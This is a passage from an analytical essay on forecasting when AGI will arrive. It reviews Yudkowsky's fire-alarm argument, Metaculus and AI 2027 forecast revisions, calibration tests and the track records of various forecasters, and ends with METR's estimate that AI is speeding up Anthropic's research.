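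Yudkowsky argues that people in a group fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about walking out. He predicted that no event would give people this kind of shared signal about AGI before AGI existed. He expected plenty of signs that it was coming, but thought people would always be able to argue about them.

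His main reason is that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most experts judge how far off it is by what they know themselves. Researchers also judge by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. A researcher who doesn't see how to solve a problem may be two years or fifty years from the answer.

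He also doubted that confident predictions of a distant AGI were based on any real model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people offered tentative answers. One was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent, and a paper that appeared within 44 days of the conference reached 70 per cent.

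The same question applies to people who expect AGI early. Anyone sure that it will arrive within five years should be able to name things that AI will do within one. If the world looks much the same fifty years before AGI as it does two years before, today's signs can't support an early date any more than a late one. One reader who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did thought his argument was not probabilistic enough. A secret project might be close to success, but the lack of any evidence for one is still weak evidence that there isn't one.

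Events since 2017 have supported much of the essay. Yudkowsky wrote that prominent scientists seemed to be waiting for certain signs, including an AI that seemed clever in conversation. ChatGPT seemed clever to many people, but researchers still did not agree that AGI was near. He also imagined sceptics in the final years before AGI pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. AI has now supplied the main ideas for at least one important paper, and the argument continues. In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that they were moving too quickly, because the report was about automating AI research and an AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other work.

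Yudkowsky was less accurate in predicting that people would be embarrassed to call AGI close until the signs were blatant. By 2025, the heads of three leading AI companies were predicting it within five years. Imminent AGI had become a respectable topic, though there was no agreement on what to do about it.

Another reader suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Governments could perhaps do something similar by choosing a test result in advance and rehearsing their response to it. Yudkowsky would object that nobody knows how much time would remain after any particular result, and that the next person to propose an alarm would choose a different result.

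### The Metaculus record

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to how much forecasts have changed. Their example is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. About 1,900 forecasters have answered it. The book's supplement gives the figures up to 2023. The later ones come from copies of the question, including one that the Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026.

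| Date of estimate | Median date for general AI | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 years |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 years |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 years |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |

Yudkowsky and Soares describe these estimates as "varying wildly year over year". That was true between 2021 and 2023, when the median moved 16 years. Since then it has stayed between 2030 and 2033. The forecasters have also become somewhat more certain. In early 2025, the middle half of the probability covered about eleven and a half years, from October 2026 to April 2038. In the second half of 2026, according to Metaculus, it covered about eight and a half years, from March 2028 to October 2036. A steady estimate can still be wrong, but people who agree on a date to within a few years are behaving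 as if they have some information.

Metaculus forecasters have also been too optimistic. Another of the site's questions is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass several tests, including the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the median forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 has passed, and the median is now September 2027. AI has since done far more impressive things than pass these tests, so the delay may be due more to the question's exact conditions than to AI's abilities.

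### The revisions by the authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published unusually detailed accounts of how their forecasts have changed. The table gives the medians from the AI Futures Project and from the group's updates in April and August 2026. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group said in April that both AGI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, so those two entries are approximate.

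| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
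| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025, as the group corrected its model and progress fell behind the scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, for several reasons. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. Coding agents had also become much more useful and popular, and Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the group respected were also repeating their early predictions. In November the group moved its dates earlier again.

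Part of the change in August may come from the authors clarifying their question. Until then, they had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and from August they assumed that nobody would.

Over longer periods, the forecasts have changed more. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020, judging from the probabilities he gave for 2040. By November 2020 he thought there was an even chance of passing the point of no return by 2030, and every median he gave from then until January 2026 fell between 2027 and 2030. Lifland's estimate went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. At first he discounted early dates because he thought people in AI safety were selected for believing them. He changed his mind in 2022 after badly underestimating how quickly AI would improve at two standard tests.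 He has forgotten exactly why he changed his estimate in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

### How much a good forecast should move

Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, and refusing to change it after two years of surprising news would be worse. The standard test is whether the changes are predictable. If you already expect next month's evidence to raise your probability from 30 to 40 per cent, you should be close to 40 now. For a well-calibrated forecaster:

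probability today = the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares successive forecasts by prominent researchers. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd did so, while several others moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The writer noted that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict changes in their own forecasts, but admitted to having a fair idea of the direction of the next change.

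The rule is slightly different for dates, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained with a 20-sided die. If you roll until you get a 1, you expect to need 20 rolls. If the first roll isn't a 1, which happens 19 times out of 20, you then expect to need 21 in total. You can therefore be almost sure that your estimate will rise, but one time in 20 it drops to 1, so the average is still 20. Good forecasters of AGI should likewise expect their dates to move slightly later whenever nothing much happens, and occasionally to move much earlier.

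Until 2025, the dates mostly moved earlier. The Metaculus median moved 19 years earlier between 2021 and early 2025, and Lifland moved his own forecast earlier five times in a row. If each of his changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in the same direction would have been one in 16. He and many others probably reacted too slowly to the evidence. Most of the more recent forecasts that Todd reviewed had erred in the same direction.

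These cases are less independent than they seem, though. Lifland, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus forecasters all reacted to the same few products and to one another, so a single surprise such as GPT-4 could have moved them all.

Readers can also check whether a forecast swings too much. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 a 25 per cent chance, then 15, then nearly 30. The squared changes add up to 0.01 + 0.0225, or about 0.03, against an expected total of 0.19, so his changes were well within what the evidence could justify. Someone who went from 20 per cent to 80 and back would already have reached 0.72, far more than the expected total for any starting probability.

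Forecasts sometimes change for reasons unrelated to new evidence. In the discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers again and decided he was closer to Lifland, remarking that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Lifland has written on the AI Futures Project's blog that, outside the model's inputs, the biggest difference between his judgement and Kokotajlo's on coding automation is probably "a pure vibes-level difference". A gap of a year or two between such forecasts may mean very little.

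The revisions are therefore good evidence that nobody can predict the year AGI will arrive, but weaker evidence that nothing can be known about the timing. A forecast that is useless for choosing between 2029 and 2032 can still give good reason not to assume that AGI is forty years away.

### Planning across a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord accepts that the date is unknown and asks what to do about it. He thinks everyone should spread their probability widely, because well-informed people disagree and most are very unsure themselves. His own 80 per cent range for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years. In forecasts from 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave very different median dates for the automation of remote work, but their ranges overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

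Forethought's essay warns officials against choosing whichever plausible date suits them. If a volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't ignore the risk just because experts also consider a quiet year plausible. Waiting for certainty won't work either, because it will probably come too late for anything but a hurried response.

Plans for a late arrival have to suit a world different from today's. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the same American president will probably be in office and the same companies will probably be leading. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, high unemployment and a Chinese chip industry that has overtaken its rivals. Ord concludes that people should rely less on plans that fit only today's politics, and avoid statements that would leave them discredited if transformative AI did not arrive in 2027.

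He also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

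The usual reply is that early dates deserve more attention than their probability suggests, because that is when the world would be least prepared and extra work would matter most. The weight that each possible date deserves is:

weight = probability of that date × how much good extra work would do if it is correct

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28 per cent chance of arrival during the current presidential term. If work aimed at arrival this term does three times as much good as work aimed at later arrival, the current term accounts for 54 per cent of the expected benefit. But work aimed at this term could also do less good than work aimed at later arrival. With only two years left, there may be no time to train researchers or negotiate a treaty, and the effort would be wasted if the case were hopeless.

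Ord agrees that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have focused too much on that possibility and neglected work that would help if there is more time. After the November revisions, Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year.

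Yudkowsky and Soares go further, and want governments to prevent superintelligence without waiting to learn how close it is. Uncertainty alone can't justify that. A mayor who doesn't know when a volcano will erupt should plan evacuation routes, but whether to empty the town this year depends on how likely an eruption is this year and how much harm leaving would do. Similarly, governments could set up the inspections they would need to halt AI development, which would be useful whether AGI is three years away or thirty. People would lose much more from an immediate halt if AGI turned out to be thirty years away, because they would give up decades of useful AI before the danger arrived.

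## Which forecasters have been right so far

If people with short timelines know something that others don't, their predictions should turn out better. Most predicted dates for transformative AI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But some old dates for human-level AI have passed, and researchers have also collected forecasts of smaller steps, such as test scores and company revenue, that they can compare with what happened.

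### The pioneers of the 1960s

The founders of AI are the closest historical match to today's AGI-focused researchers. They knew the machines of their day better than anyone, and many had thought about what a general machine mind would need. Several of them expected human-level AI far too soon.

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the early predictions about AI and dated the peak of optimism to between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will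 remain outside the machine's realm".

People often make the early predictions sound worse than they were. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he added in the same passage that people would keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quote may be unreliable, because Minsky denied saying it and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

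Other researchers were more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a survey about when computers would match adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. Those who expected it to take longest did best, since nobody had built such a machine by 1992 and few would say anyone had by 2022.

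So the boldest experts of that period were less accurate than many of their colleagues. That is a reason to be cautious about bold experts now, but the evidence comes from a handful of people guessing about a field less than 20 years old. They had no measured trend to extend, whereas forecasters now have METR's time horizon.

There is no record of how people working specifically on AGI did in those decades. The full table in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives 1988 as the median date predicted by seven general AI researchers before 2000, and its entry for AGI researchers is empty. AI Impacts' summary table seems to attribute the 1988 median to AGI researchers because the row is missing a blank cell, which shifts every figure one column to the left. Most of the seven predicted dates that were far too early, but their results don't show whether AGI researchers did better or worse.

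### A comparison of experts and non-experts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions, or 34 per cent, put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive.

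Armstrong and Sotala had misread their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached a prediction. It marked people who relied on expert intuition, whether their own or someone else's, so an expert who gave a detailed argument counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

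Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Experts and laypeople clearly differ in the dates they give, so it is wrong to cite the study as proof that they agree. It is too early to judge whether the experts' dates are more accurate, because most of them haven't arrived. The resemblance to past failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already come, so the failures leave out nearly everyone who expected a long wait.

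Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become accurate when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Human-level AI arrives at most once, so nobody can practise predicting it. People who forecast next year's test scores do get this feedback.

### Researchers' forecasts of single tasks

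Grace's surveys of AI researchers also covered specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the forecasts with what AI could do by 2023. The 352 researchers in the 2016 survey had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their median dates were too early for six and too late for six. Only one error fell outside their 90 per cent range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

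The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none arrived late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

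Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable and give much the same answer whenever they are asked. If so, they will always predict that a moderately hard task is about six years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the six-year shift that a constant waiting time would produce. On this account, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the tasks that sounded moderately hard happened to be achieved about when the group predicted.

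The researchers were also poor at judging which tasks AI would do first. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. One of their largest corrections was still too small. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. AI was proving such theorems by 2026.

### Superforecasters against experts

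The surveys didn't reward accuracy, so many respondents may have answered without much thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that did reward it. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

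Four of them concerned what AI could do. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. For these three tests, the table gives the probability each group assigned to AI scoring as high as it did. The fourth row gives the probability of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the last row averages all four. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

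| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of the four outcomes unlikely, but the experts were less wrong. Their probabilities were 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count that as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is near the typical ratio, about 2.8. If the outcomes had been independent, we could multiply the four ratios, which would put the advantage at about 65.

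Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts were also more optimistic about green technology, where progress was slower than either group forecast. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may simply be optimistic about the technology in their own field, which improves their forecasts only when progress is fast.

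The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so a good overall score mostly reflects caution, and a forecaster could earn one while being badly wrong about AI.

In other contests, AI experts did worse than professional forecasters. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he later ran a second contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress both times and that experts underestimated it even more. Knowing about AI therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions than being skilled at forecasting.

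### Forecasts for 2025

Most people in these comparisons did not have short timelines. The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 mostly did, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Test | Earlier best score | Median forecast | Result |
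|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning, where 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were close on three tests, too low on two and far too high on none. Some of the forecasting was easier than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24 per cent and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 per cent, so later respondents had less progress left to predict.

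Respondents were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old; the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

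Respondents who expected a great deal from AI also overestimated how much the public would care about it. They thought 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

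People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than those with later dates, but their overall accuracy was about the same, with the later group very slightly ahead. This is the most direct check available on whether short timelines reflect superior knowledge, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. But it mostly compares people with short timelines to people whose timelines were only a little longer, since 90 per cent of the sample expected HLMI by 2040. Someone who expected it in 2100 might have done much worse.

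Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the survey. Her result suggests that at least some people who study transformative AI closely are good at forecasting a year ahead, but one person's result isn't enough to judge them as a group.

### How *AI 2027* did

*AI 2027* made dozens of detailed predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, checked the early ones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means that it kept pace. In February they put the overall pace at about 0.65, so a change that took a year in the scenario took about a year and a half in reality. By July, with more data, the pace looked closer to 0.75.

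Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72, but the best system reached only 74.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions were also accurate, including that coding agents would spread quickly while general personal assistants struggled to find users.

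The figure of 0.65 depends on debatable choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the predictions within each category. Giving every prediction equal weight raises the pace to 0.75, or to 0.84 using the median. METR's time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but that curve was drawn incorrectly, and against a corrected one the pace was 1.04. Part of the shortfall in how much AI speeds up research came from a lowered estimate of the starting point, so that part doesn't mean the speed-up grew unusually slowly.

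The scenario was moderately too fast on most measures that people can check. It described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and they expected reality to be slower on average. Many forecasts that sounded more sensible in April 2025 were further from the truth. In a comparison published in October 2026, Todd estimates that progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, however, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

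### Expert panels and company leaders

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Much of the evidence on experts and superforecasters comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The five-year gap between forecast and result overstates the error, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five,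 and a commenter pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how far METR's 80 per cent time horizon would rise by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR's measurement of Claude Mythos had passed the public's median forecast and almost reached the other groups' medians.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or contribute substantially, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved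 another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

Todd has a stake in the comparison. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His conclusion that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred supports that article. He also chose which forecasts to compare and scored his own. He does report his mistakes, though. He expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. He gave only a 7 per cent chance of AI solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the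 end of 2026 may prove too high.

His verdict on company leaders sounds more favourable than the numbers behind it. He says that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18, which is a delay of up to a year, or up to three times the predicted wait. We don't know whether longer forecasts would slip by a similar number of months or by a similar proportion. If someone predicts AGI in two years, the first would mean waiting up to three years and the second up to six.

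Company leaders' most famous predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September and judged that only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code that year. The site is anonymous and deliberately collects the most publicised predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Even so, its list is a useful check on the idea that executives have been nearly right about everything.

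### Why the errors point one way

Since 2022, most wrong forecasts of AI performance on tests of ability have been too low, though there are exceptions, such as SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts of other things have often been too high. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters competing for prize money underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, numbers of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by late 2026.

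When forecasts keep underestimating progress, anyone who always predicts fast progress has an advantage, whether or not they understand its causes. Simon and Good predicted fast progress and were wrong for decades, but someone with the same habit in 2022 would have looked wise. A group's record would be more convincing if it had predicted which things would move quickly and which slowly. The published AI researchers could hardly do this in 2022. The AI Digest respondents correctly expected fast progress on most tests, but they missed the growth in revenue and expected a surge of public concern that did not happen.

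Many of the listed successes and failures are also not independent of each other. MATH and MMLU appeared in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey both got SWE-bench Verified wrong, and FrontierMath appears in that survey and in Todd's comparison. Scores on different tests also tend to rise together because a better general model does better on most of them. Todd traces many of his own errors to a single judgement. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and several of his forecasts were wrong as a result.

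### From test scores to general intelligence

The forecasts scored so far are mostly about how fast AI is improving, but a date for AGI also depends on how far AI still has to go. If a forecaster expected AGI in 30 years and then learns that AI is improving one and a half times as fast as expected, the new estimate is 20 years. Another forecaster who agrees about the speed but thinks the remaining distance is half as great would estimate ten years. Test scores from the past three years can't show which of them is right.

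Epoch AI notes that a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. RE-Bench is meant to measure the automation of AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many experiments at once. Predicting RE-Bench scores accurately therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is right about how soon AI will replace AI researchers.

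The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled short-term questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. It found almost no relationship between accuracy and estimated risk. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others. Accuracy on AI questions could still be linked to predicted AGI dates, because the estimates were about danger, not about when AGI will arrive, and only some of the settled questions concerned AI.

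These comparisons also don't measure AGI-focused researchers as a group. The tournament's experts worked in several fields, and the expert panel includes economists and policy researchers. *AI 2027* and many of the AI Digest responses come from people closer to that group. Their forecasts for 2025 were good, and on most measures better than those of the published AI researchers, but no one has asked a representative sample of each group the same questions.

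Some of the tournament's longer forecasts come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he has said so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters. We would learn little from the opposite result about which group understood the problem better, because the superforecasters gave it 99 per cent and the experts 91.

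## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Short and long forecasts differ most over whether AI will speed up its own development. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is four years away at the historical rate of progress. At twice that rate, it is two years away. If the rate starts at double and then doubles every year, it is about 15 months away.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. It added that no AI could yet design its own successor without people. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of the size of the speed-up, and many forecasters changed their predicted dates because of it.

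### What METR saw at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

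The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then

Anthropic's estimated rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

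The answer depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The internal models make the steeper trend much clearer. But when METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

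Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. All of this evidence concerns tasks with clear goals, and METR is unsure how closely scores on such tasks track what AI can do in the wider world.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, and people could have invented those without help from AI.

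That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but he thought the gain was probably too small to speed up progress a great deal.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80 per cent. They called this judgement substantially uncertain.

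Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined METR's two central figures into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7. Splitting the speed-up on a logarithmic scale gives the same answer:

AI-driven acceleration = (overall acceleration)^(AI's share) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The same formula shows how much the figure depends on METR's two estimates:

| Overall acceleration | If AI accounts for 50% | If AI accounts for 80% |
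|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3.0 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the overall acceleration is only 1.3 or 1.4, the table gives figures within about 0.01 of that range. A factor of 1.7 would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most of the other measures its authors have checked.

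### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They wrote quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They used several simple calculations and one detailed model:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
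| Extend the growth in staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

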